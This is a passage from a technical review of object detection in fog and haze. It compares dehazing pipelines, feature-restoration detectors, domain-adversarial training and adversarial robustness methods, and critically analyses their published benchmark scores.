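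Feng and colleagues conclude that even the best dehazer does not match a detector trained on hazy images. Their results on synthetic haze clearly support this. A Faster R-CNN trained on hazy images scored 48.7, almost four points more than the pipeline with RIDCP. On real haze it scored 33.4 compared with 24.2, but this gap overstates the disadvantage of dehazing, because the haze-trained detector had also been fine-tuned on 400 real hazy photographs and the detector used with the dehazers had trained on none. Another haze-trained detector, VFNet, scored 25.6 on real haze without this fine-tuning and 35.6 with it. Nearly all of the advantage on real haze therefore seems to come from the real photographs. Trained only on synthetic haze, VFNet did about as well as a detector trained on clear images and run on RIDCP's output, although this comparison involves two different detectors.

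Dehazing methods have continued to improve image quality. Zhou and colleagues compared more than 30 of them on five sets of satellite and aerial images, using 12 measures of image quality. They found that recent transformer and diffusion models improved SSIM by 12% to 18% on average. The HazyDet results suggest that this is only weak evidence for a similar gain in detection.

### Giving the dehazer a better target

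The clear photograph may not be the best target for a dehazer that serves a detector. *Rethinking Image Restoration for Object Detection* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2022) changes the target by running an adversarial attack in reverse.

They start from the obvious alternative, which is to train the dehazing network R on a sum of two losses:

L = ℓ(D(R(x)), y) + λ ‖R(x) − x̂‖

Here x is the foggy image, x̂ is the clear one, D is a detector with fixed weights, ℓ is its detection loss and y is the true boxes and classes. A large λ produces attractive images that the detector may misread, and a small λ produces artefacts. Sun and colleagues also argue that there may be no value of λ that works, because the two gradients can pull the output towards a compromise that satisfies neither goal, even if an image that satisfies both exists close to the clear photograph.

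They therefore look for that image first and train the network on it afterwards. The search is PGD with its sign reversed, starting from the clear photograph plus random noise. In place of the plain gradient g, it uses two running averages, m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g and v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g², both corrected for having started at zero. Each step changes the altered photograph x′ by

x′ ← x′ − α · sign(m / (√v + κ))

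where κ is a tiny constant. The dehazing network then trains for ten more passes through the data with the foggy image as input and the altered photograph as its target. The detector's weights never change, so its accuracy on clear images that bypass the dehazer stays the same.

The two averages come from Adam, a standard optimiser, and Sun and colleagues present its adaptive step size as an advantage over the plain gradient. As they write the algorithm, however, the adaptive part has no effect. The update uses only a sign, and dividing by √v + κ, which is always positive, does not change it. Only momentum, the averaging of past gradients, still affects the update.

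In the group's own tests, a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images scored 48.6 AP50 on PASCAL VOC photographs with synthetic fog. When MSBDN, a dehazing network trained in the ordinary way, processed the images first, the detector scored 73.7. Training MSBDN on the altered targets raised this to 74.6, and doing the same with GridDehaze raised its score from 75.1 to 75.5. Targets made with an older attack that uses no momentum gave 74.3 and 75.5, so the new search added very little. The altered targets raised AP but lowered PSNR, from 28.7 to 27.9 dB for MSBDN and from 27.4 to 27.0 dB for GridDehaze.

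Ordinary dehazing produced by far the largest gain, about 25 points. GridDehaze helped as much as MSBDN here but lowered the score on HazyDet. How much a dehazer helps probably depends heavily on whether the test fog resembles the fog in its training images.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, repeated the method with newer networks. They call it "adversarial training", although it does not train the detector to resist anything. The table gives AP50 with ordinary targets and with altered ones.

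| Dehazer and detector | Synthetic haze | RTTS |
|---|---|---|
| SFNet, YOLOv10 | 77.9 → 79.1 | 45.5 → 46.6 |
| ConvIR, YOLOv10 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 46.1 → 46.6 |
| SFNet, YOLOv8 | 79.2 → 80.8 | 48.9 → 49.1 |
| ConvIR, YOLOv8 | 80.5 → 80.9 | 49.3 → 49.5 |

The gains on real haze are consistent but small, between 0.2 and 1.1 points. On a hazy version of COCO, with a third dehazer, the altered targets lowered the stricter average mAP from 33.8 to 33.4.

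The gains may be small because the dehazing network cannot reproduce such faint changes. Its PSNR of 27.9 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 10 brightness steps. If the perturbation in the target is at most 8 steps, the network's errors are larger than the pattern it should learn.

### Dividing a perturbation by the transmission

A dehazer also changes any perturbation that an attacker has added to the foggy image. Suppose the attacker adds δ to a pixel and the dehazer knows A and t exactly. Its output is then

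A + (I + δ − A) / t = J + δ / t

The dehazer recovers the clear scene but also divides the perturbation by the transmission, t, which amplifies it. For the car 100 metres away in the earlier example, t is 0.135, so a perturbation of 8 steps becomes one of about 59. The same division restores the contrast between the car and the road from about 7 steps to 51, so the perturbation is 1.16 times as large as the contrast both before and after dehazing. Clipping at black and white removes some of the amplified perturbation but can also remove part of the scene.

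An adversarially trained detector can even do worse behind a dehazer. If it has learned to withstand changes of up to 8 steps in clear images, the dehazer can amplify a perturbation of that size to as much as 59 steps on distant objects. At 100 metres, the attacker would have to change the foggy image by no more than about one step for the result to stay within the 8 steps. At 10 metres, where t is 0.82, a perturbation of 8 steps grows only to 10. The benefits of the two defences therefore do not simply add up when they are used in series, and the protection weakens most for distant objects.

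This amplification can do harm even without an attacker. Rounding a pixel to a whole number can introduce an error of half a step. At 100 metres, that error grows to 3.7 steps, and sensor noise of 2 steps grows to 15.

Errors in the dehazer's estimates of t and fog brightness affect the image differently. If it estimates t as 0.2 when the true value is 0.135, it restores only about 35 of the 51 steps of contrast. If it overestimates the fog's brightness by 3 steps, it makes everything at 100 metres about 19 steps too dark. The brightness error lowers PSNR but preserves the contrast, which could be one reason a low PSNR did not prevent good detection on HazyDet.

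This arithmetic applies to exact pixel-by-pixel inversion. A neural network can suppress random noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels, but PGD perturbations are not random, and an adaptive attack computes its gradient through the dehazer.

### How sensitive the cascade is

Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of amplification on trained networks. They use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network f can magnify the difference between two inputs:

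‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ C ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Exact dehazing at a transmission of 0.135 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.135, or about 7.4. For a neural network, the worst-case magnification of tiny changes around one image is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. When two networks run in series, their combined Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their individual constants.

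On PASCAL VOC images with synthetic haze, the norm was between 1 and 3.5 for the dehazer ConvIR and nearly ten times larger for the detector YOLOv8. Zhao and colleagues describe dehazing as a smooth operation and detection as an abrupt one, because a tiny change in the input can flip a class or move a box. The dehazer leaves small errors that the detector magnifies. When Zhao and colleagues varied the haze density slightly, nearly half of the detector's features shifted, even after dehazing.

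The tenfold difference depends on the units chosen for the outputs, because a dehazer outputs pixel values while a detector outputs scores and boxes. A norm above 1 means only that the network magnifies some changes, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they write that slight variations will inevitably grow. Their observation that the detector's features shift is more direct evidence of instability.

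Their remedy, LR-YOLO, removes the separate dehazer and makes dehazing a second task for the detector. A small additional network takes the features from the first three stages of the backbone and reconstructs the clear image from them. Training minimises

L = L_det + 10 L_res + 0.01 ‖∇_θ f_θ(x)‖

where L_res is the reconstruction error and the last term penalises weights for which a small change would greatly alter the output. Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that the reconstruction task makes the backbone less sensitive. It assumes that, for at least one training image, lowering the reconstruction error also lowers the sensitivity, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their measurements during training are more convincing, since sensitivity did fall when they added the task.

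All the scores below are AP50. GDIP, the strongest rival on RTTS, trains a set of adjustable image filters together with the detector.

| Method | YOLOv10, synthetic haze | YOLOv10, RTTS | YOLOv8, synthetic haze | YOLOv8, RTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 50.5 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 45.3 |
| ConvIR before detection | 79.9 | 46.1 | 80.5 | 49.3 |
| GDIP | 79.2 | 47.2 | 81.0 | 50.3 |
| LR-YOLO | 82.5 | 49.2 | 83.3 | 53.2 |

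LR-YOLO gains 2.0 and 2.9 points on RTTS over the best rival. The table also shows that little of a dehazer's benefit carries over from synthetic to real haze. ConvIR adds 26 to 29 points on synthetic haze but only about 4 on the real haze of RTTS. With RT-DETR, a transformer detector, ConvIR raises the score on synthetic haze from 51.5 to 76.0, but the RTTS score stays at 43.7.

Even the 4 points may not be due to dehazing. In a separate ablation, YOLOv8 trained on the hazy images without either of the two new loss terms scored 49.3 on RTTS, the same as when ConvIR dehazed its input. YOLOv10 scored 46.0, compared with 46.1 with ConvIR. The lower scores for the detector alone in the table presumably come from training on clear images. If so, training directly on synthetic haze improved detection in real haze as much as adding a separate dehazing network did. Adding the reconstruction task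 raised YOLOv8's score from 49.3 to 51.3, and also adding the weight penalty raised it to 53.2.

The same study contains a rare test of PGD training in real haze. Zhao and colleagues trained YOLOv8 adversarially on the synthetic hazy images and tested it on RTTS, where it scored 40.8, 8.5 points less than the ordinary version. Other groups have also found that adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate in fog. But Zhao and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget for this detector or its scores under attack or in clear air. Adversarial training without a suitable backbone lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean PASCAL VOC images by 22 points, so a general loss of accuracy could account for the whole difference.

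LR-YOLO improved in haze even though it also became less sensitive to small changes, which, by the earlier argument, should make a detector ignore faint outlines too. The reason may be that reconstructing the clear image requires the early features to retain those outlines, while PGD training has no such requirement. The comparison with PGD training covers only accuracy on RTTS, so it does not show that LR-YOLO would withstand an attack.

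### Adapting the dehazer to the density of the fog

A single dehazing network has to correct both thin haze and dense fog, which need very different amounts of amplification. *ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) divides the work among three networks. A classifier estimates the density of the fog and sends the image to the network for light, medium or heavy fog. These networks have two, four and six stages respectively, and each stage imitates one step of an iterative solution of the scattering model.

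The training loss also depends on fog density. One term adds the estimated fog back to the dehazed image and compares the result with the original foggy input. Its weight rises from 0.3 in light fog to 0.9 in heavy fog. A second term, which takes the remaining weight, compares the dehazed image with the clear photograph using features from an image classifier. A third term penalises any haze that the density estimator still finds in the dehazed image.

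The classifier assigned 99.8% of 5,000 synthetic test images to the right class. The task was fairly easy because the fog had only three densities, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 per metre. These correspond to visibilities of about 100, 50 and 33 metres, so even the "light" fog is dense by meteorological standards. Sorting the images saves time, since the three networks together average 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 45 for a fixed six-stage network.

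PSNR fell from 23.95 dB in light fog to 21.78 dB in medium fog and 19.39 dB in heavy fog, even though the largest network processed the images with the densest fog. This drop is consistent with lower transmission amplifying every error.

The detection results are much more modest than the gains of up to 13 points claimed in the abstract. On RTTS, a YOLOv8 detector scored a mean of 56 on images dehazed with ADAM-Dehaze, 55 with RIDCP and 51 or 52 with the other methods. AlHindaassi and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on their own synthetic fog and list no score without dehazing, so the table does not show how much any of the methods helped. They also used only the light-fog network on RTTS, so the one-point lead over RIDCP cannot be evidence for choosing the network by fog density.

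### What dehazing does to clear images

Most images from a road camera contain no fog, but a dehazer that runs all the time processes them too. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) measured the effect of this on a three-part pipeline, using mAP on clear and foggy street scenes. A small, fast detector finds regions that may contain objects, a modified AOD-Net called AOD-NetX concentrates its dehazing on those regions, and a larger detector then processes the result.

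| Pipeline | Clear | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv5x | 68.1 | 58.2 |
| YOLOv5s, AOD-NetX, then YOLOv5x | 49.0 | 61.5 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 52.4 | 49.5 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv8x | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| YOLOv8n, AOD-NetX, then YOLOv8x | 51.5 | 61.1 |

With region-guided dehazing, both YOLOv5x and YOLOv8x scored higher in fog than in clear air. On clear images, they scored 7.5 and 0.9 points lower, respectively, than they did without dehazing. With plain AOD-Net instead of region-guided dehazing, they scored 19 and 9.5 points higher on clear images and only 3.3 and 2.1 points lower in fog.

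Plain AOD-Net raised the scores on clear images by 12 and 9 points, which is surprising because those images should have had no haze to remove. It may have improved the contrast of dull street scenes, or the tests may have differed in some other way. Until someone explains this gain, the experiment is good evidence that dehazing can harm detection on clear images, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much harm is typical.

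Kumar and Chadha, who ran the experiment, suspect the training data, because AOD-NetX trained mostly on foggy images and had few examples from which to learn to leave a clear image unchanged. If the network wrongly assumes fog in a clear scene, dehazing with the scattering model can turn dark areas black. With an assumed fog brightness of 0.9 and transmission of 0.7, a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 gets the value 0.9 + (0.2 − 0.9) / 0.7 = −0.1, which the program clips to black. Everything darker than 0.27 also becomes black, so the detector can no longer distinguish the car's wheels from its body or its shadow. The multi-stage design may also contribute, since mistakes by the first detector determine where the dehazer works. The published scores do not separate the two possible causes.

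Kumar and Chadha propose dehazing only when there is fog, using a haze estimator that switches the dehazer on above a threshold. Clear images would then go straight to the detector, which would keep its full accuracy on them. The high accuracy of the classifier in ADAM-Dehaze suggests that such a switch is feasible, although that classifier had no class for clear images and sent every image to one of its dehazers. Thin haze near the threshold would also be harder to classify than its three widely separated densities. A single decision for the whole image is also crude when nearby cars are clear and distant ones are not.

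An attacker who can alter the image could also fool the switch. Making a foggy image pass for a clear one, or the reverse, can turn the dehazer off when the detector needs it or on when it does harm. RobustDet also used a small network to choose how to process each image, and small attack steps could mislead it. Kumar and Chadha also suggest training the dehazer on both clear and foggy images, which would at least limit the damage from a wrong decision.

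## Restoring features and adapting the detector to fog

Detecting an object requires much less information than dehazing an image, which means recovering the brightness of every pixel. *FogGuard* (Gharatappeh, Neshatfar and colleagues, 2024) describes a car in fog with only its two fog lights visible. Reconstructing the car's image would require the colour, make and shape of its body, but two lights at the right height above the road may be enough to detect it. Several groups have therefore tried to repair the detector's features instead of the image, so that the backbone produces roughly the same features from a foggy photograph as from a clear one of the same scene.

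A dehazer computes its output from the foggy image alone, so it adds no information about the scene. It can help a detector only by putting the existing information into a form that the detector was trained on, and the detector's own layers can learn to do the same. Dehazing can even lower accuracy, which dropped sharply in *TogetherNet* when the researchers ran detection on the network's dehazed output instead of the original image. They suspect that restoration weakens some features and produces images unlike those the detector trained on.

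Running two networks in series is also slow, because the detector has to extract features again from the dehazer's output. In *FR-DETR*, Nguyen and Le (2026) measured RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, at 54 images per second alone and 17 with the dehazer ConvIR in front of it.

Restoring only features produces no dehazed picture, which is a drawback when people also need to see the scene. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep the picture for this reason in *FriendNet*. Like Sun and colleagues, they leave the detector's weights fixed and train only the dehazer. The detector first runs on the hazy image, and its predictions become a mask that shows the dehazer where objects are likely to be. Training adds the detection loss to the restoration loss. The mask omits objects that the detector misses in the haze, so the dehazer gets less guidance about the objects that most need restoring.

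### A branch that only training uses

TogetherNet adds a second task to YOLOX-s, a small one-stage detector. The backbone receives a foggy image and sends its features to the neck and head, which detect objects, and also to a restoration branch, a short stack of upsampling layers that estimates the clear image. Training needs the labels and the clear version of every foggy image. It minimises

L = 0.2 L_det + 0.8 L_res

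where L_det is the detection loss and L_res is the mean squared error between the branch's output and the clear photograph. Because the gradient of L_res also reaches the backbone, the backbone has to keep whatever the branch needs to redraw the scene, including faint outlines that the detection loss alone might let it drop. The detector runs without the branch after training. LR-YOLO later used much the same arrangement, and RobustDet's feature reconstruction did something similar for attacked images.

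In 2022, TogetherNet reported a large gain in real haze, scoring 61.6 on RTTS after training on the synthetic fog of VOC-FOG, compared with 51.2 for plain YOLOX-s trained on the same images. Adding only the restoration branch to YOLOX-s raised its score to 56.1, and training the full detector without the branch lowered its score from 61.6 to 55.0. Some of the gain comes from other changes, such as a transformer block in the backbone, which stay in the network at test time and help to raise the processing time from 18 to 31 milliseconds per image.

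These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the two loss weights by comparing scores on RTTS, which is also the test set. The score ranged from 53.8 to 61.6 across the weights they tried. Halving both weights from 1 to 0.5 raised the score from 53.8 to 57.7. This change kept the two tasks equally weighted and only halved the gradients, much as a lower learning rate would, so some of the gain credited to restoration may come from smaller training steps.

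### Keeping the hazy features as well

*D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (Chu, 2024) describes D-YOLO, which is built on the small detector YOLOv8n and compares features directly instead of redrawing the image. During training, the detector's backbone processes the foggy image while a separate network, DarkNet53, processes the clear version. An adapter of a few layers converts the hazy features F_h into dehazed features F_d, and a loss pulls F_d towards the clear features F_c at three resolutions.

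The loss does not require the two sets of features to be equal. For each channel, a softmax over all positions in the image turns the values into shares that add up to 1, which show where the channel is most active. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clear shares p_c and the dehazed shares p_d:

L_guide = Σ p_c log(p_c / p_d)

The sum covers all positions, and the loss averages over images and adds up the channels. Adding a constant to a whole channel leaves its shares unchanged, so the loss compares only the pattern within each channel. D-YOLO scored 43.0 on RTTS with the KL loss, but only 34.7 with a loss that made the adapter copy the clear features value by value. Plain YOLOv8n trained on the same synthetic fog scored 38.1.

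D-YOLO also keeps the original hazy features, in case the adapter removes something useful or does its job badly. A fusion module computes a map T from the sum of the two sets and blends them:

F = conv₁(F_d) · σ(T) + conv₂(F_h) · (1 − σ(T))

The sigmoid function σ keeps the weights between 0 and 1, so the network can use mostly the dehazed features in one part of the image and mostly the hazy ones in another. The clear-image network is not needed at test time, but the adapter and the fusion module are, and they raise the processing time from 25 to 33 milliseconds.

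In Chu's ablation, most of the improvement came from using both sets of features. The clear guide and adapter alone raised the score only from 38.1 to 38.9. Keeping the hazy features in a second branch raised it to 41.7, and adding the fusion module raised it to 43.0. Chu did not test two branches without the clear guide, so the larger network may account for part of the gain.

### A teacher that processes the clear image

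FogGuard trains YOLOv3 to produce the same features in fog as in clear air, and adds nothing to the detector. Gharatappeh and colleagues first train a teacher on clear PASCAL VOC photographs and real foggy images from RTTS. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. For each clear photograph, a depth-estimation network called MiDaS supplies the distances, and the program renders fog of random density. The student processes the foggy version and the teacher the clear one. Alongside the detection loss, the student minimises the difference between their features:

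L_feat = (1/n) Σ_l ‖F_l(fog(x); θ_student) − F_l(x; θ_teacher)‖² / a_l

F_l is the output of layer l, n is the number of layers compared, and a_l is the number of values in that layer. Real foggy images have no clear version, so they contribute only to the detection loss. Only the student runs at test time, so detection is as fast as with an ordinary YOLOv3. Xu and colleagues also used a teacher on clean images, but their student processed attacked images instead of foggy ones.

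FogGuard averaged 69.8 on real haze over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Training without the feature loss, which amounts to ordinary training on foggy images, gave 62.4 ± 3.3, and the teacher scored 65.2 ± 2.8. The gain in the abstract is larger, from 57.8 for YOLOv3 to 69.4, but in the results table the 57.8 is the score of a different detector, IA-YOLO.

Gharatappeh and colleagues also tested how much realistic depth matters by replacing the MiDaS estimates with the formula used for VOC-FOG, which makes fog thickest in the centre of every picture. The score on real haze fell to 63.3 ± 5.0, while the scores on synthetic fog rose slightly. This fits the concern that a detector can learn a pattern from VOC-FOG that real fog doesn't have, but the evidence is limited because the real test set had only 432 images and the runs varied by several points.

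### Separating high and low frequencies in the features

More recent designs try to separate the useful part of a feature map from the part that fog has spoiled. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a map x with H rows and W columns as a sum of wave patterns:

f(h, w) = Σ_i Σ_j x(i, j) cos(πh(i + ½)/H) cos(πw(j + ½)/W)

Here h and w are the vertical and horizontal frequencies. When both are zero, the cosines equal 1 and f is the sum of all values in the map. Many networks compute each feature channel's weight from its average value, which is this sum divided by HW. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UniDet-D* that this method ignores every frequency except the lowest.

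UniDet-D divides the channels into groups and measures each group at a different frequency. Learned switches turn individual frequencies on or off, and an extra loss term penalises the number left on. The detector also has a restoration branch, with the same loss weights as TogetherNet. On synthetic fog, the switches raised the score from 78.6 to 80.1.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of clear, rainy, foggy and snowy images. It scored 78.9 in synthetic fog and 80.0 on clear PASCAL VOC images, where a YOLOX-s trained only on clear images scored 79.1. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but training on mixed weather did not.

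The comparison with TogetherNet is less certain. Zhang and colleagues give it a score of 78.2, but *TogetherNet* reports 85.9 on what appears to be the same synthetic test set. UniDet-D beats only the lower score. Zhang and colleagues report no score on RTTS or Foggy Cityscapes.

FR-DETR adds two modules to RT-DETR. The first predicts two cut-off frequencies for each feature map and separates the high frequencies from the low ones. It uses the high frequencies, which contain edges, to decide which positions to emphasise, and the low frequencies to decide which channels. The second module takes the detector's ten most confident initial predictions and strengthens the features around each one before the next round of prediction, using weights that decrease gradually with distance, but it doesn't help with objects the detector has missed completely.

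FR-DETR keeps all its components at test time, and its speed falls from 54 to 32 images per second. After training on synthetic fog, it scored 48.4 AP50 on RTTS, compared with 47.0 for plain RT-DETR. On clear images, it scored 82.6, compared with 81.7. In an ablation on synthetic fog, the high frequencies alone raised the score from 80.9 to 81.6, the low frequencies alone to 81.5, and both together to 81.9. Fixed cut-offs did nearly as well as predicted ones, scoring 81.5 to 81.7, so choosing frequencies for each image seems to matter little.

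### Comparing scores on real haze

The table below lists each RTTS score beside the score of the same type of detector trained on foggy images without the added method.

| Method | Detector | Training images | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TogetherNet (2022) | YOLOX-s | 9,578 with synthetic fog | 51.2 | 61.6 |
| D-YOLO (2024) | YOLOv8n | 9,578 with synthetic fog | 38.1 | 43.0 |
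| FogGuard (2024) | YOLOv3 | VOC photographs with synthetic fog and 3,026 real RTTS images | 62.4 | 69.8 |
| FR-DETR (2026) | RT-DETR, ResNet-18 | 8,111 with synthetic fog | 47.0 | 48.4 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because FogGuard was trained on labelled RTTS images and tested on only 432 other images from that dataset, while the other three detectors were trained on no real fog.

Even TogetherNet and D-YOLO, which were trained on fog generated with the same formula, do not have comparable scores. Another detector, MS-DAYOLO, scores 52.4 on RTTS in *TogetherNet* and 38.9 in Chu's results. One reason may be the number of objects counted. *TogetherNet* lists 29,597, exactly the number left after excluding those that Li and colleagues marked as difficult. Chu lists 41,164, which seems to include the difficult ones. Chu also does not state how much overlap a box needs to count as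 correct. There is no simple way to convert between the two sets of scores, because IA-YOLO, also tested in both studies, scores about 36 in each.

Improvement over the baseline is a fairer measure, and it has been smaller in the newer studies. TogetherNet gained about ten points in 2022, LR-YOLO four in 2025 and FR-DETR 1.4 in 2026. The gain may also depend on backbone size. When Nguyen and Le used a larger backbone, ResNet-34, FR-DETR's lead in AP50 over plain RT-DETR shrank to half a point.

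### Domain-adversarial training

TogetherNet and D-YOLO can train only on synthetic fog, because they need a clear version of every foggy image. Domain-adversarial training can also use real foggy photographs that have neither labels nor clear versions. Its domain classifier D receives the features F(x) of an image and outputs the probability that the image is foggy. The classifier learns to minimise

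L_dom = − Σ_clear log(1 − D(F(x))) − Σ_foggy log D(F(x))

while the backbone and the detection head learn to minimise

L_det − λ L_dom

The detection loss L_det covers only the labelled clear images. Because of the minus sign, the backbone's loss falls as the classifier's error grows, and λ sets the strength of this effect. A gradient-reversal layer between the backbone and the classifier makes it possible to train both, with their opposing objectives, in one backward pass. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The classifier is not used at test time, so the detector runs at its usual speed.

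DA Faster R-CNN (2018) uses two such classifiers, one for the whole image and one for individual objects. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (Wang, Shen and Lauer, 2024) lists its results in the densest fog the paper uses from Foggy Cityscapes, with a density of 0.02 per metre. With the older VGG-16 backbone, Faster R-CNN scored 20.1 after training only on clear images, 27.6 with domain-adversarial training, and 44.0 after training on labelled foggy images. Domain-adversarial training therefore closed less than a third of the gap between training on clear images and training on labelled foggy ones.

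The adversarial objective penalises any difference that the classifier can detect, including differences that are useful for detecting objects. Yang, Mi and colleagues identify two such problems in *Object Detection in Foggy Scenes by Embedding Depth and Reconstruction*. Clear and foggy photographs rarely show the same scene, so the distances to objects in them also differ, and aligning their features can remove information about depth. The photographs also contain different objects, and aligning the features of a car in one with those of a motorcycle in the other can create false signs of objects.

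Mohamed and Huang observed that streets in real fog also have fewer vehicles and pedestrians. A classifier could therefore identify foggy images by their emptier roads, and training would then push the backbone to discard information about how many objects are present.

There is evidence from night driving that alignment can harm detection. In results listed by Wang and colleagues, a detector that combined domain-adversarial training with teacher-student training scored 38.5 at night, while one trained only on daytime images scored 41.1.

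### Predicting the fog instead of naming the weather

A plain domain classifier gives one kind of answer, clear or foggy, although fog affects a distant car much more than a near one. Sindagi, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions*, use what the scattering model says about the image. Their discriminator tries to predict a map of the haze from the features, and the backbone learns to make this prediction fail. They also insert residual feature recovery blocks, which compute a correction and add it to the distorted features:

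F′ = F + R(F)

The haze-prior loss removes information about the fog from the features, and the recovery blocks are meant to repair the damage the fog has done to those features.

Yang and colleagues use the same kind of discriminator and write its loss as

L_prior = ‖D(F(x_clear))‖² + ‖t − D(F(x_foggy))‖²

where t is the transmission map of the foggy image, which the dark channel prior estimates. The discriminator should output zero everywhere for a clear image and the transmission map for a foggy one. As written, this choice of targets is odd. Transmission falls with distance, so the target for a distant, badly obscured region is close to the zero that stands for a clear image, while the target for a nearby region that is still easy to see is far from it. The loss would put the most pressure on the parts of the image that fog has damaged least. Using 1 − t as the target would reverse this.

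Yang and colleagues add several parts to counter the side effects of alignment. A small network estimates depth from the features, so the backbone cannot discard that information. A loss requires the predicted transmission t to agree with the estimated depth, since −log t is proportional to distance in uniform fog. A decoder reconstructs the dehazed image from the features, which discourages the backbone from encoding objects that aren't in the image. The detector also labels dehazed versions of the foggy images and trains on its high-confidence labels. Only the backbone and the detection head remain at test time.

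On Foggy Cityscapes, this detector scored 47.6. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-101 backbone, trained only on clear images, scored 28.1 on foggy images and 50.1 on clear ones. They report a score for Sindagi and colleagues' method of 40.0 in their table and 39.3 in the text, but that method used a larger ResNet-152 backbone. DA Faster R-CNN scored 38.5 with ResNet-101, so these figures do not show a clear advantage from the haze prior and recovery blocks in Sindagi and colleagues' method.

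### Adversarial Defense Teacher

Adversarial Defense Teacher (ADT), by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to combining perturbation training with adaptation to fog. It trains Faster R-CNN on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones, and runs PGD on the foggy images.

PGD needs labels to compute a loss, so a teacher supplies them. The teacher and the student have the same architecture and start from the same detector, trained on clear images. One training step then runs as follows:

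1. Enlarge a foggy image and run the teacher on it. Keep the boxes that score above 0.8 as pseudo-labels.
2. Shrink the image and its pseudo-labels, and alter the image with ordinary augmentations such as blur, colour changes and blanked-out patches.
3. Run PGD on the altered image to raise the student's loss on the pseudo-labelled objects.
4. Train the student on the perturbed foggy image with the pseudo-labels, and on clear images with their true labels.
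5. Update the teacher's weights: θ_teacher ← 0.9996 θ_teacher + 0.0004 θ_student.

In the last step, the teacher becomes a running average of past students, with each student's influence halving about every 1,700 updates. The enlargement helps the teacher find small objects, and the shrinking makes the student learn to recognise them from fewer pixels. The method uses only one ordinary detector at test time.

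Wang and colleagues add the perturbations because blur and colour changes often barely change the student's predictions, so it learns little from them. In one of their examples, a perturbation too faint to see made the detector label a rider as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.99. The attack raises both the classification loss and the box loss, but only for objects in the pseudo-labels. It excludes the background because the teacher misses many real objects, and attacking those areas would treat the missed objects as background too.

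In a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, ADT scored 54.5 AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes across three fog densities, 2.6 points above the next best method. In the densest fog alone, it scored 51.1, less than a point ahead of the next best. ADT therefore seems to help least in the densest fog, where detection is hardest.

The ablation separates the effect of the perturbations from that of the teacher and student:

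| Training | AP50, three fog densities | Stricter average AP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student only | 49.3 | 26.4 |
| With PGD on every batch | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| With PGD and the change of scale | 54.5 | 29.6 |

Training on perturbations thus added 2.7 points. The score rose with the share of attacked batches, from 50.3 when PGD ran on 30% of them to 51.2 at 70% and 52.0 at 100%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. But the ablation has no control with random noise of the same size, which would show whether the student improves because the perturbations are harmful or just because the images are more varied.

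The baseline with only a teacher and a student already matched a Faster R-CNN trained on labelled foggy images, which scored 49.2. The unlabelled foggy images show the same streets as the labelled clear ones, which helps explain this result. Real foggy photographs usually show different scenes from the clear ones, so the gains may be smaller there. Wang and colleagues did not test ADT on real fog.

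The next table compares AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes for detectors adapted from Cityscapes. All are versions of Faster R-CNN trained without labels for the foggy images.

| Method and source of the figures | Backbone | Clear training only | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA Faster R-CNN, densest fog (Wang and colleagues) | VGG-16 | 20.1 | 27.6 |
| DA Faster R-CNN (Yang and colleagues) | ResNet-101 | 28.1 | 38.5 |
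| Depth and reconstruction (Yang and colleagues) | ResNet-101 | 28.1 | 47.6 |
| ADT, densest fog (Wang and colleagues) | VGG-16 | 20.1 | 51.1 |
| ADT, three densities (Wang and colleagues) | VGG-16 | 29.9 | 54.5 |

DA Faster R-CNN's scores in the two studies differ by 11 points, so its performance depends heavily on the backbone and the test conditions. D-YOLO's 24.5 on Foggy Cityscapes is not comparable with these scores, because D-YOLO was trained on VOC photographs instead of street scenes and Chu tested only five of the eight classes. Plain YOLOv8n scored 19.9 in the same test. FR-DETR scored 26.6 AP50 on foggy Cityscapes scenes, compared with 21.2 for RT-DETR, but that experiment used six classes and training data that mixed fog, rain and snow.

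ADT's gain seems to conflict with the result of Zhao and colleagues, whose YOLOv8 lost 8.5 points on RTTS after PGD training on synthetic haze, but the two experiments differ. ADT leaves the labelled clear images unperturbed, never attacks the background, and was tested on the same kind of synthetic fog it trained on. The main text gives neither the perturbation budget nor the number of PGD steps, so ADT's perturbations may also be much weaker. If so, ADT would resemble Det-AdvProp, which used very small perturbations as data augmentation and improved slightly in fog.

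Wang and colleagues report ADT's accuracy only on images without an attack, so its resistance to attacks is unknown. The published evaluations of TogetherNet, D-YOLO, FogGuard, UniDet-D and FR-DETR do not include attacks either. ADT is the most likely of these to have some resistance because it was trained on perturbations, but it starts from an ordinary ImageNet backbone, which limited robustness in Li, Chen and Hu's experiments. Its training also included no attacks designed to make the detector report an object on an empty road, so it may have little resistance to them.

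## Attacks on hazy images and on the dehazing stage

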